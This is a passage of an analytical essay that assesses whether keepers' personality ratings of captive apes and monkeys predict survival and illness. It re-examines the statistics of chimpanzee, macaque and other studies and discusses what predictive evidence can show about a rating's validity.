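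These explanations are reasonable, but the journal's reviewers pointed out in the published reviews that Altschul and colleagues invoked captivity when a trait failed to predict survival and set it aside when a trait did predict it. If captivity can hide an effect of dominance, it might also create an effect of agreeableness. For instance, an aggressive male in a zoo can't leave the group as easily as a wild one, and his keepers may house or handle him differently. In response, the team scaled back its evolutionary claims.

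Research on the same population gives little support to the explanation that agreeable chimpanzees suffer less stress. One chapter of Altschul's doctoral thesis, *Chimpanzee personality and its relations with cognition and health* (2017), combines blood test results from 177 of the Yerkes chimpanzees into a measure of allostatic load, the wear on the body from long-term stress. Allostatic load was associated with agreeableness in American and Japanese people, but with dominance in the chimpanzees. Altschul concluded that the ratings that predicted stress had little in common with those that predicted early death.

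### One result among twelve

Because the study made twelve comparisons, six traits in each sex, the male agreeableness result has to pass a stricter test than usual. The confidence interval is enough to work out how strong the male agreeableness result is on its own. The calculation uses logarithms, because hazard ratios multiply:

ln(0.66) = −0.416

standard error = (ln 0.89 − ln 0.49) / 3.92 = 0.152

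−0.416 / 0.152 = −2.7

A result 2.7 standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.006. If agreeableness made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur in about six of every thousand such studies.

The simplest correction for the other tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here 0.006 × 12 is about 0.08. So if none of the six traits mattered in either sex, the chance of at least one result this strong would be at most about 8%, which is above the usual 5% limit. The age-adjusted hazard ratio shows a larger effect but has a wider interval, and its p-value of about 0.01 becomes 0.12 after the same correction.

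Whether 12 is the right number of tests to correct for depends on what the researchers predicted. If they had predicted in advance only that agreeableness would lengthen life, and had tested this in males and females, there would be two tests and the p-value would be about 0.013. The published article does contain this prediction, but it also has one for every other trait: longer life for animals high in extraversion, openness, neuroticism or conscientiousness, and shorter life for dominant ones.

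But the team finalized those predictions after the analysis. The reviewers complained that the hypotheses in the submitted version were "post hoc in nature", meaning that the team had looked for patterns and explained them afterwards. According to one comment, evolutionary theory would predict that dominant animals die sooner, because they put more into strength and competition, and that agreeable ones live longer. The team rewrote the whole introduction around this theory. This made the final article clearer, but its prediction about agreeableness can't count as one made before the results were known, so 12 is the fairer number.

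The survival tree gives the result some support. Programs of this type normally correct for the number of variables they try at each split, so the p-value of 0.027 probably already includes some of the correction for multiple testing. But the tree uses the same deaths as the regression, so it can't replace data from new animals. Overall, the evidence that agreeable male chimpanzees live longer is suggestive. Testing a single prediction, written down beforehand, on a second sample would be more informative than any statistical correction.

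### The 2016 version of the chimpanzee study

Two years before the article, the same group reported a different result in a preprint, *Longevity and personality in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Altschul, King and colleagues, 2016). The preprint used data on almost 600 chimpanzees rated in Europe, Australia, Japan and the United States. These must be largely the same animals as in the article. Extraversion was the strongest predictor of survival (coefficient −4.74, p < 0.0001), followed by agreeableness (2.87, p < 0.01) and dominance (1.64, p < 0.05).

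In the 2018 article, the hazard ratio for extraversion is 1.04 in males and 1.15 in females, and neither is distinguishable from 1. The team wrote that they were surprised to find no association.

The preprint used an accelerated failure model, which estimates how much a trait lengthens or shortens the time until death, whereas a hazard model estimates how the trait changes the risk of death at each moment. In an accelerated failure model, a positive coefficient normally means a longer life. By that convention, the signs in the preprint are odd, because they imply that if agreeable chimpanzees lived longer, extraverted ones died sooner, which is the reverse of the gorilla result. Yet the abstract presents extraversion as important for health in both species.

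The coefficients are also strangely large. In the usual form of the model, one extra unit on a trait multiplies survival time by exp(b), where b is the trait's coefficient. A chimpanzee rated one unit higher on dominance would then live about five times as long (exp(1.64)), which is implausible. The coefficients must be on some other scale, possibly years.

The extraversion result had disappeared by July 2017. Altschul's thesis covers 538 chimpanzees, the same number as the article, and reports that only agreeableness predicted longer life. So the result changed before the journal's reviewers became involved. The reviewers did ask for a better adjustment for age. The submitted version used straight lines and simple curves based on each animal's date of birth, and the final version used flexible curves based on its age when rated. According to the team's reply, this changed only the result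 for openness in females.

The extraversion result most likely disappeared because the 2018 article starts each chimpanzee's record at the age when the animal was rated, which corrects for left truncation. Without that correction, a false result for extraversion can easily arise because extraversion falls with age. Keepers will almost certainly rate a 10-year-old chimpanzee as more extraverted than a 40-year-old. If both records start at birth, the older animal appears to have survived forty years in which the data could never have shown its death. All the early deaths will come from animals rated young, most of which are extraverted, so extraversion will seem to shorten life and its coefficient will be negative, as it was in the preprint.

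This is an inference from the direction of the error, and other differences between the versions could have contributed, such as the 2018 model's separate underlying risk for each group of chimpanzees. The published data for the 2018 article include each animal's age at rating and at follow-up, so anyone could easily run the analysis with and without the correction and see whether the extraversion result comes back.

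Agreeableness pointed towards longer life in the preprint, the thesis and the article, although the article found this only in males. All three used much the same chimpanzees, so this isn't replication, but it does mean that the agreeableness result depends less on choices about the model than the extraversion result does. A small p-value doesn't protect against a wrong model. The preprint's p-value for extraversion was far smaller than any in the later article, and the result still didn't last.

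### Whether the three species agree

A replication would need the same rating to predict the same outcome, in the same direction, in new animals. By that standard, none of the three studies replicates another. Survival was linked to extraversion but not agreeableness in gorillas, and to agreeableness but not extraversion in male chimpanzees. The orang-utan result comes from a different rating form.

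The gorilla and chimpanzee results for extraversion may disagree less than they appear to. A statistically significant estimate can be close to a non-significant one, and the interval for chimpanzees is wide enough to include a fairly large survival benefit. The trait is also defined differently in the two species, with curiosity counted as part of extraversion in gorillas but as part of openness in chimpanzees. Openness was associated with longer life in female chimpanzees until the researchers adjusted for age.

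The orang-utan result is consistent with the pattern in either of the other two species. In an earlier study, Weiss and colleagues had personality and well-being ratings for 140 orang-utans, and well-being was higher in those rated more extraverted, more agreeable and less neurotic. The orang-utans who lived longer may therefore have been the sociable ones, as in gorillas, or the gentle ones, as in male chimpanzees. A survival analysis using the personality ratings might distinguish these possibilities, but with 25 deaths it would probably be too imprecise.

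Altschul and colleagues consider social life the remaining difference between the species that could explain why extraversion helps gorillas but not chimpanzees. In a gorilla group, one or two males have exclusive access to several females. Chimpanzees live in larger communities where both sexes mate with many partners. The researchers suggest that for male chimpanzees, getting on well with others matters more than spending a lot of time with them. An agreeable male may keep his position through cooperation and father fewer offspring at a time, but over a longer life.

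The cited monkey studies offer some support, since more sociable baboons and female rhesus macaques live longer. Among female blue monkeys, however, sociability was linked to survival only for those that kept the same partners over time, so the quality of a relationship may matter as well as the amount of contact.

The mating-system explanation came after the results. If extraversion had predicted survival in chimpanzees but not in gorillas, someone could have argued that sociability matters more in a large community, where an animal has many relationships to manage. Because the mating system can explain either pattern, the observed pattern is weak evidence for the explanation. Researchers could test it by using it to predict what they would find in another species. Orang-utans are a good candidate because they are semi-solitary in the wild, and an explanation based on social life should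 give a definite prediction about whether extraversion helps them survive. Altschul and colleagues recommend studying bonobos, and comparing many species while accounting for how closely related they are.

The gorilla researchers suggested that the link between extraversion and long life may go back to the common ancestor of gorillas and humans. Chimpanzees also descend from that ancestor, so if the link is that old, chimpanzees must either have lost it or still have it too weakly to detect from 187 deaths.

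Researchers have also compared the ape results with findings in people, but a match is more likely by chance than it seems. People who are more agreeable, more extraverted, more conscientious or less neurotic live longer on average. With six traits that could each lengthen or shorten life, there are twelve possible single results, and four of them match the human findings. A result produced by chance would therefore match about one time in three. With the four traits used for gorillas, it would match three times in eight.

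In all three studies, animals lived longer if people who knew them rated them favourably on some social or emotional quality. That would help a zoo decide which animals to watch. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular dimension, such as agreeableness, measures the trait it is named for, because that dimension would have to predict survival consistently.

### The wild chimpanzees of Gombe

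Most of these difficulties would be smaller in a wild population with long records, such as the chimpanzees at Gombe. In 2014 the National Evolutionary Synthesis Center (NESCent) in the United States funded a project by Weiss on these chimpanzees. NESCent's *The Personalities and Life Histories of the Gombe Chimpanzees* describes a plan to link more than 50 years of records of behaviour, births and deaths with field assistants' ratings of about 120 of the same animals. Weiss intended to test the ratings against rank, fertility and survival time.

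The main result, published in 2023 in *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, concerned rank and fertility. The team derived six traits for the males from ratings on 19 items. They calculated each male's daily rank from the calls that chimpanzees make when they submit to one another, and identified the infants' fathers with genetic tests. The records covered 37 years.

Males rated higher on dominance and lower on conscientiousness, the pushy and impulsive ones, reached higher ranks. They also fathered more offspring, even compared with other males of the same rank at the time. If pushiness helped males early in life and harmed them later, these relationships should have changed as the males aged, but the team found no such change. They concluded that the usual account, in which animals trade success now against success later, may not apply to species that live long and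 breed slowly.

Neither conscientiousness nor dominance was clearly related to survival in captive males. The ratio for conscientiousness was 1.11, with a wide interval. These results don't contradict the wild ones, because a trait could help a wild male father offspring without affecting how long a captive male lives.

The Gombe study fails the first requirement for predictive evidence, however, because many of the outcomes came before the ratings. The field assistants rated some chimpanzees that had already died, and they had followed many of the others for years. They knew which males had reached the top rank and would naturally rate those males as dominant. This is less of a problem for the results on fathering offspring, since the assistants would have found it hard to tell from watching which male had fathered an infant. But they saw the matings, and they may have known the results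 of earlier genetic tests.

A survival analysis could avoid the problem by starting each chimpanzee's record on the day it was rated and counting only later deaths. The ratings were complete before the project began in 2014, so the chimpanzees alive then now have at least twelve years of follow-up. They also live in the wild, where they face the predators, disease and hunger that zoos protect their apes from.

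## Ratings, illness and injury in monkeys

Captive apes live so long that a survival study can take decades. Monkeys in research centres often fall ill or get hurt, and the centres record each treatment, so researchers can check ratings against health within a few years. Researchers can also infect monkeys that people have already rated, which zoos would not do to apes.

### The virus experiments

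In *The relationship of personality dimensions in adult male rhesus macaques to progression* (Capitanio, 1999), raters scored adult males on 25 adjectives while the monkeys still lived in the groups they were born into. About a year and a half later, the researchers infected 18 of them with simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), which is related to HIV and causes a disease like AIDS in macaques. They also exposed these monkeys to either stable or unstable social conditions.

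The ratings formed four dimensions: sociability, confidence, equability and excitability. Early in the infection, the amount of virus declined in the more sociable males, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell faster, and their antibodies against another virus, rhesus cytomegalovirus, rose.

This design is about as good as predictive evidence gets, because the ratings came first, a laboratory measured the outcomes, and the researchers knew when each animal was infected. But with only 18 animals, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass the usual 5% test. Only links that looked strong could therefore count as findings, and such estimates tend to be too high. The researchers also compared four dimensions with several measures at several times.

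The same laboratory later called this analysis exploratory and ran a more demanding test. Capitanio, Abel and colleagues (2008), in *Personality and serotonin transporter genotype interact with social context to affect immunity*, ranked 88 rated males by sociability, which combined "affiliative", "warm" and not "solitary". They chose animals from the top and bottom of the ranking and infected 24 of them at least nearly two years after they were rated. The monkeys met in small groups for 100 minutes a day, three to five days a week. Half always met the same two companions, and the other half met groups whose size and members changed daily. The vets who decided when to put a sick animal down didn't know the hypotheses or which group it was in.

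The infected males lived between 56 and 713 days. The amount of virus in the blood ten weeks after infection predicted survival well, with a correlation of −0.73. Sociability did not correlate significantly with the amount of virus at ten weeks, so the most important part of the 1999 result was not clearly replicated.

Sociability did predict some earlier events, but only in the changing groups. Less sociable males in those groups behaved submissively on more days during the first two weeks (a correlation of −0.76). They also had higher activity in a set of genes that respond to viruses (−0.75). By the sixth week, sociability no longer predicted behaviour in either type of group.

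A rough calculation shows why a link to survival would have been hard to find. The gene activity at week two correlated 0.77 with the same activity at week six, which correlated 0.54 with the amount of virus at week ten. If each step affected survival only through the next one, the correlation between sociability and survival in the changing groups would be

0.75 × 0.77 × 0.54 × 0.73 ≈ 0.23

With 12 infected animals in the changing groups, a correlation would need to be about 0.58 to pass the 5% test.

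Even the early results have two weaknesses. First, males met only others of their own type, sociable or unsociable, so an unsociable male may have submitted more because of his companions rather than his own temperament. Second, the stable and changing groups may differ less than their separate results suggest. For submission, the correlation in the stable groups was about 0.1 in size (p = 0.73). Comparing it directly with the −0.76 in the changing groups gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the sign of the stable-group correlation.

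### Diarrhoea in young macaques

The largest study of ratings and illness is about diarrhoea, which is common in captive macaques and sometimes kills them. Gottlieb, Del Rosso and colleagues (2018), in *Personality, environmental stressors, and diarrhea in Rhesus macaques*, used data on 1,930 animals born at the California National Primate Research Center. At three to four months old, each infant spent 25 hours in a cage away from its mother or companions while a technician tested it. The technician then rated it on scales of 1 to 7, having known it for only about a day, much less time than a zoo keeper would have. The ratings formed four dimensions: nervous, gentle, confident and vigilant.

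The researchers then searched health records from birth to about the age of three. Vets or other staff had treated 693 of the animals (36%) for diarrhoea at least once. Some bouts came before the rating, but the records cover a much longer period after it.

In their review, Norman and colleagues describe the result in two ways that seem to conflict. In their table, nervous and gentle monkeys had a lower risk of chronic diarrhoea with relocations, and confident ones a higher risk, but in the text they write that nervous and gentle monkeys were more likely to have chronic diarrhoea. The two descriptions match different outcomes in the original article. The directions of effect in the table match how ratings changed the effect of relocation on *ever* having diarrhoea, so the word "chronic" there is a mistake. The text matches the direct link between ratings and *repeated* bouts among monkeys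 that had already had one.

For ever having diarrhoea, none of the four ratings mattered at the average number of relocations, which was 4.22. Each extra relocation raised the odds (the chance of diarrhoea divided by the chance of avoiding it) by about 16% for an average animal. Ratings changed the size of that increase. For monkeys raised in the large outdoor cages, the printed coefficients imply that one standard deviation of nervousness multiplies the odds by

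exp(−0.02 − 0.09 × (relocations − 4.22))

The table gives the results for three of the ratings. A value above 1 means that animals rated higher had greater odds of diarrhoea.

| Relocations | Nervous | Gentle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.40 |

Gottlieb and colleagues interpret this to mean that temperament matters under stress and hardly matters otherwise. The table supports this less clearly. Nervous monkeys had lower odds of diarrhoea than others if staff moved them often but higher odds if staff rarely moved them, and the two effects are proportionally similar in size. The effect at one relocation looks small in the article's chart because diarrhoea was less common among animals moved once. The model also assumes that the effect changes steadily with each relocation, so it couldn't show an effect that appeared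 only after many moves.

The associations were different for repeat bouts. Among animals that had already had diarrhoea, those rated one standard deviation higher on vigilant had about 27% more repeat bouts. The same difference in rating was associated with 25% more repeat bouts for gentle, 14% more for nervous and 16% fewer for confident.

These estimates are probably less certain than they appear. Gottlieb and colleagues used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but repeat bouts had a mean of about 1.0 and a variance of about 2.5. Some of the excess variance comes from differences in how long they followed each animal. If none of it did, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 1.6, and correcting them would leave only the result for "vigilant" significant at the 5% level.

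### Injuries and other illnesses

Robinson, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Rhesus macaque personality, dominance, behavior, and health*, studied 85 macaques at centres in Oregon and California. Raters scored the monkeys on 12 items from the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, and the researchers counted injuries and illnesses in each animal's veterinary records. They also watched each monkey for almost four hours on average and worked out its rank. Their model, which allowed for extra variance in the counts, fitted much better than a Poisson model.

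Macaques rated higher for confidence or anxiety had fewer injuries. An increase of one standard deviation in rated anxiety was associated with about 42% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval 15% to 61% fewer). For confidence, the estimate was 59% fewer, but the interval was wide (3% to 83% fewer). Neither rank nor observed behaviour clearly predicted injuries.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that monkeys low in confidence get injured because they don't fight back, while anxious monkeys avoid injury by leaving before a fight starts. This would explain why confidence and anxiety are not the opposites a reader might expect. The researchers proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and most of the anxiety measure was unreliable. Of its four items, "anxious" was fairly reliable at 0.64 after averaging over raters, but "erratic" reached only 0.32, "quitting" 0.21 and "cool" 0.07.

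None of this is predictive evidence, because the veterinary records ran from each animal's birth to the end of the study and the ratings were made near the end. The technicians who looked after the monkeys may have remembered their wounds when rating them, and an injury may also have made an animal more fearful. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this reverse causation. Norman and colleagues suggest that ratings might help managers predict which monkeys will be injured in new groups. Testing this would require rating the animals before they join the group.

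Adding the ratings, behaviour, rank and sex to the model did not improve its predictions of illness. This is weak evidence that the traits don't matter, since only 32 of the 85 animals had ever been ill. The estimate for rated confidence is compatible with anything from 29% fewer illnesses to nine times as many for each standard deviation increase in the rating.

*Personality as a predictor of general health in captive golden snub-nosed monkeys* (2013) studied an endangered Chinese species prone to gut disorders. Raters scored the monkeys first, and the researchers then used 27 months of later illness records, which is the right order for testing prediction. Less aggressive monkeys had more and longer illnesses and worse digestive symptoms. Excitable monkeys and those rated low on "mellow" also had poorer digestion. Sociability was linked to poorer digestion among young monkeys but better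 digestion among older ones.

Gottlieb and colleagues cite a study of adult rhesus macaques in which colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, was more common in animals with below-average hostility. Two studies in different species therefore link low aggression with gut disease, which makes the result more believable. They also make it harder to claim that gentle primates are healthier in general, as the longer lives of agreeable male chimpanzees might suggest.

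### Do traits matter mainly under stress?

Norman and colleagues conclude from these studies that personality affects health in combination with stress and surroundings, and that there is little evidence that it leads to particular health outcomes on its own. The psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed this "interactionist" view for people in 1991. It would explain why a rating could be linked to illness in one colony but not in another. It also means that a study could miss a real effect by mixing animals from different conditions. In California, for example, nervousness made no difference to the odds of diarrhoea for monkeys relocated four times, so a researcher who ignored relocations might have concluded that nervousness never matters.

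The evidence for this view is mixed. The early results of the virus experiment and the results on ever having diarrhoea support it. But gentle and vigilant macaques had more repeat bouts at an average number of relocations, and the snub-nosed monkeys' aggressiveness predicted illness in a model with no measure of stress. Neither result shows that stress is irrelevant, because even a monkey that is never relocated may find captivity stressful.

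The direction of the effect is a bigger problem, because nervous macaques suffered least from being moved, when one would expect them to suffer most. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that cautious animals cope well with change, while bold ones do best in stable surroundings. But the nervous animals also had more repeat bouts of diarrhoea, and among infants that staff raised in a nursery, nervousness went with about 80% higher odds of ever having it. Gentler monkeys had more repeat bouts if they came from the large outdoor cages and fewer if they came from the nursery.

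Some of these combinations are probably chance findings. The two models started with 56 terms combining a trait with relocation or upbringing, and 12 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Eight of the 12 also came from the model of repeat bouts, whose standard errors are probably too small.

If a trait can be linked to an outcome positively in some surroundings and negatively in others, almost any result can fit the interactionist view, and a successful prediction is weak evidence that a rating measures its trait. The view becomes testable when researchers say beforehand which trait will matter, in which conditions and in which direction. Capitanio and colleagues did this in their 2008 virus study, predicting that unsociable males in changing groups would have more conflict, altered hormones and immune responses, and then more virus. The first parts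 of the prediction held up early in the infection, but sociability did not predict the amount of virus.

### Sociability in wild monkeys

Altschul and colleagues cite studies of wild and free-ranging monkeys that link sociability to survival, though in female blue monkeys the link holds only when bonds last. These studies mostly scored sociability from recorded behaviour, such as how often an animal groomed or sat near others, instead of asking people for their impressions. This prevents a keeper's general liking for an animal from influencing the scores.

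There is some evidence that social life might affect survival partly through stress hormones. *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons* reports that stress hormone levels predict survival in baboons at Amboseli in Kenya, even after allowing for rank. The article also cites work suggesting that early hardship may affect later hormone levels partly through weak adult bonds. It is still unclear whether the hormones shorten life or only reflect something else that does.

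The blue monkey result suggests that a sociability rating could miss how long an animal's bonds last. A monkey that grooms many partners briefly and one that keeps the same few partners for years might both look sociable, and the items in the macaque sociability rating ("affiliative", "warm" and "solitary") don't distinguish between them. Raters could score how lasting the bonds are if researchers asked them to.

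It's also uncertain how far rated and recorded sociability measure the same thing. Capitanio and colleagues report that macaques rated as sociable spend more time in friendly contact. However, *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations* found no association between ratings and observations in Japanese macaques. The ratings produced a friendliness dimension and the observations produced sociability and grooming dimensions, but monkeys rated as friendly did not reliably score high on either observed dimension. The survival of sociable baboons is therefore good evidence that social behaviour matters for a monkey's health, but it doesn't validate a keeper's rating of "friendly".

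## The argument that prediction is the strongest evidence

Links with illness and death are only part of the evidence for primate ratings. For chimpanzees, Altschul and colleagues also list agreement between raters, stability over years, inheritance from parents, and relations with observed behaviour, brain anatomy and variants of particular genes. Many researchers nevertheless give prediction special weight. *Predictive validity*, an entry in an online glossary, calls it "a very strong test of a measure", though a demanding one, because researchers have to find the same people again later.

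The case for ranking prediction above the other evidence goes like this:

1. Someone other than the rater records the outcome, so a mistake that the raters share can't make the rating and the outcome match.
2. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is informative.
3. Outcomes such as death matter in themselves.
4. Prediction is therefore better evidence than agreement, stability or recorded behaviour.

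Each of the first three claims is partly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the question is whether a rating measures the trait it names.

### Mistakes that raters share

Suppose all the keepers at a zoo believe, wrongly, that chimpanzees with big ears are gentle. Their gentleness ratings will agree. The ratings will also be stable, because ears don't change much, and they will look inherited, because big-eared parents tend to have big-eared offspring. A researcher who checked only agreement, stability and inheritance would conclude that the keepers had detected the animals' temperament. Testing whether the ratings predict survival would probably expose the mistake, since big ears presumably don't help a chimpanzee live longer.

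This is a good reason to value prediction, but only if the keepers' mistake is unrelated to the outcome. If the keepers instead wrongly believe that small males are gentle, and small males live longer for some physical reason, such as less strain on the heart, then "gentle" will predict a long life even though the keepers know nothing about gentleness. Having somebody else record the dates of death doesn't solve this, because the ratings follow a real difference between the animals, in size rather than gentleness.

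Researchers can control for body size if they weighed the animals, but not for things they didn't record. Altschul and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measures of rank, social networks or intelligence, and the keepers' ratings may partly reflect any of these. In defence of the ratings, they cite an earlier study which found that projecting human qualities onto chimpanzees had little effect on the scores. That finding makes one kind of shared mistake less of a concern, but it doesn't address the others.

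### Predictions that could have failed

A successful prediction is informative if it would probably have failed had the rating been worthless. Cronbach and Meehl argued that when a finding contradicts a theory, researchers may rebuild the theory, but the new version has to be "exposed to fresh risks". Meehl later developed this idea, arguing that a theory gains support by passing tests that it would be likely to fail if it were false.

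Predicting a link between ratings and survival seems easily risky enough to be a good test. If keepers' ratings of agreeableness were worthless, a single planned test at the usual 5% level would find a clear link in the predicted direction only about 2.5% of the time. But the risk shrinks as studies grow. Meehl pointed out that almost any two facts about people are related at least slightly, so a big enough study will find a clear link in one direction or the other. A worthless theory then has about an even chance of predicting the right direction. The ape studies, with 187 deaths at most, are far smaller than that, but some studies of people follow many thousands.

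How risky a prediction is also depends on which results the researchers would count as a failure. Altschul and colleagues predicted that neurotic chimpanzees would live longer. Neurotic people have shorter lives on average, but some studies link the worry and vigilance in neuroticism to longer ones, so a result in either direction would have matched some earlier findings. For dominance, they linked high rank to stress in their introduction and predicted a shorter life, but noted in their discussion that high-ranking chimpanzees are generally less stressed as long as the hierarchy is stable.

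Conscientiousness is the clearest case. The team wrote that if conscientious chimpanzees didn't live longer than others, this would suggest that conscientious people live longer because of human habits such as exercise. They found no link and drew that conclusion. The inference is sensible, but it means the study didn't really test the rating, because a link would have counted in the rating's favour and the lack of one was treated as a finding about people.

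According to Cronbach and Meehl, a prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the trait, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Researchers who trust the test may blame the theory, but they then need new data to test the revised theory, normally before they publish it. For conscientiousness, that could mean checking whether more conscientious chimpanzees live longer in the wild, where no keepers look after them.

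One scale's success is also weak support for the rest of a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a form that measures interest in various occupations. Most college students who scored high on engineering interest were working in engineering 19 years later. That is impressive, but Cronbach and Meehl thought it gave little reason to trust the form's other scales, because an interest in engineering might settle early while an interest in art or social work was still changing. If thirty scales had all predicted careers, it would be petty to doubt the thirty-first. Only one of the chimpanzee questionnaire's six dimensions predicted survival, and only in one sex.

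Cronbach and Meehl give the most weight to successful predictions of outcomes that have little in common. Their example is a scale built to pick out hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, among professional actors, and among school pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible. High scores also predicted dropping out of school, and supervisors described nurses with high scores as unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl say any clinician who knew the scale could have guessed all of these results.

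It is hard to think of a rival explanation that covers both hunters and actors, whereas many things could connect a keeper's rating with a long life. In apes, the dominance rating comes closest to having such varied support because it is linked to attacks, rank and number of offspring, though the first two are close to what keepers mean by "dominant".

### The importance of the outcome

Death matters more than whether a chimpanzee approaches an unfamiliar object. Zoos need predictions of illness and death to decide which animals to watch, and this is a good reason to run survival studies. But the importance of death doesn't help show that a rating that predicts it measures agreeableness. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks. If a block test predicts how well people work, the employer can use it without knowing why it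 does.

*Prediction and Validity*, a conference paper on measuring differences in how flexibly people think, argues that researchers often claim to have measured a psychological quality because their score predicted something, even though a score can be useful for prediction without measuring that quality.

Knowing why a rating works matters when conditions change. If "gentle" predicts survival only because small males live longer, the rating will stop predicting survival in a group where all the males are about the same size. A rating that does measure gentleness might fail in some groups too, but researchers would have a better idea of when. Cronbach and Meehl describe a counsellor who has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation for which nobody has calculated a correlation. The counsellor has to rely on general knowledge about anxiety, which helps only if the test measures anxiety.

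Important outcomes may even be worse tests of a trait than trivial ones. An ape can die of heart disease, an infection, a fall or a fight, so any one trait can account for only a small part of the differences in lifespan. Similarly, according to the glossary entry, few measures have later consequences that anyone would expect them to predict very strongly.

### Human traits and life outcomes

Most of the evidence on how well traits predict important outcomes comes from studies of people. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007) reviewed research on death, divorce and occupational success, using only studies that measured people's traits first and followed them afterwards. Personality traits had effects about as large as those of socioeconomic status and cognitive ability, which few researchers doubt are important, though none of the effects was large.

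Many of the links between traits and life outcomes also replicate. In 2019 the psychologist Christopher Soto tested 78 published links in new samples, using methods fixed in advance. About 87% of them reappeared in the expected direction, and they were typically 77% as strong as first reported. But the participants mostly described their own traits and their own lives in the same survey, so this is concurrent evidence, and someone in a gloomy mood might have rated both poorly.

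Even a strong correlation can be uninformative if the trait and the outcome overlap. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older‐Age Health and Wellbeing*, cite a study of 168 American students in which life satisfaction correlated at 0.47 with extraversion and −0.48 with neuroticism. They note that unpleasant feelings are part of the definition of both neuroticism and poor wellbeing, so the researchers were partly measuring the same thing twice.

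The human research that most resembles the ape studies began with 1,208 Scottish children born in 1936. Their teachers rated them at about age 14 on characteristics that researchers combined into a measure of dependability, which is similar to conscientiousness. An earlier study, which Harris and colleagues describe, found that less dependable children were more likely to die before 66, as were those with lower IQs. Children low on both had the highest risk. Like keepers, the teachers knew the individuals they were rating, and they can't have influenced death records half a century later.

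Harris and colleagues then studied 174 of the same people at about age 77. The teachers' ratings did not predict the participants' health or wellbeing. Childhood IQ and social class did, apparently because they affected how much education people got.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The sample of 174 was small, and some of the people whom undependability had harmed most were already dead. Only about 27% of those invited took part, and filling in a long questionnaire takes some dependability, so the volunteers may have been too alike in that trait for a difference to show.

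The ratings may have predicted early death partly because teachers saw children from better-off homes as more dependable, and those children lived longer because of their circumstances. In that case, the ratings would be like the keepers' belief about small males.

Researchers studying people can sometimes trace the steps between a trait and an outcome, which makes explanations of the link easier to check. Harris and colleagues cite a study that linked childhood conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion to better health 40 years later through education or health habits. Conscientiousness was also linked to better health directly. Nobody has traced the steps between agreeableness and a long life in chimpanzees.

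### What makes a rating valid

Cronbach and Meehl held that a criterion can settle whether a test is valid only if people accept it as an adequate definition of what the test should measure. Typing speed, for example, is a fair definition of being a fast typist. But "agreeable" doesn't mean "long-lived", so survival can't settle whether a rating measures agreeableness. It can support the rating only when combined with a theory that agreeable animals live longer.

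They compare this with a questionnaire about attitudes to the church. Churchgoers should score higher than other people, and if they didn't, something would be badly wrong with the questionnaire. A perfect match would also be suspicious, because some people who approve of the church stay at home. Survival is a weaker test of agreeableness than attendance is of attitudes to the church, because almost everyone would expect churchgoers to like the church more, while researchers still disagree about why a gentle male chimpanzee should live longer.

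*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition that leaves out prediction. Under this definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A male chimpanzee's rating for gentleness is valid if his gentleness led the keepers to give him a 6. The rating could be valid even if it predicted nothing, and predicting death extremely well would not be enough to make it valid.

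Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. For ape ratings, this would mean finding out what the keepers saw, what they remembered and how they turned it into a number. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because researchers can't observe gentleness directly to check whether it caused a rating. They have to rely on indirect evidence, which can include successful predictions.

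The standards that American professional associations publish for educational and psychological tests are more permissive. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, explain that in the 2014 edition validity belongs to a particular use of the scores, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Researchers can draw on five sources of evidence:

- the content of the test
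- the thinking that people do when they respond
- the way the items relate to each other
- the relation of the scores to other variables
- the consequences of using the test

Predictive evidence belongs to the fourth source, along with concurrent evidence and comparisons between groups. The list isn't a ranking, and Sireci and Benítez want researchers to combine all their evidence into a single argument. By this standard, a survival study is the most direct evidence for using a rating to decide which apes need more check-ups, but much less direct evidence for using it to describe an ape's character.

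The other sources of evidence can reveal things that prediction would miss. In one study, Spanish and Dutch people rated how important family was in their lives. Interviews then showed that the Spanish participants were thinking of their extended families, as the Spanish word suggests. The Dutch word refers only to the nuclear family, so the two groups were answering different questions. Interviews could also show whether two keepers mean the same thing by "gentle", which survival data could not.

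Their example of evidence from other variables is a group of 178 adult students who took two sets of tests in reading and mathematics. The two reading tests correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics tests at 0.67, while the correlations between reading and mathematics were between 0.45 and 0.50. The lower correlations matter as much as the higher ones, because if reading scores had predicted mathematics scores as well as they predicted each other, the tests might have been measuring only general ability at school.

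### Ratings that predict for the wrong reason, and traits that predict nothing

A rating can predict death because the keepers noticed an illness, as may have happened with the orang-utans' well-being ratings. The prediction then succeeds even though the rating measured health rather than the intended trait, which is a problem for anyone who ranks prediction as the strongest evidence.

In the other case, the trait is real but has nothing to do with death. Altschul and colleagues cite evidence that conscientious chimpanzees in captivity are more diligent, as the name suggests. The trait had no detectable link with survival, but the rating may still be good.

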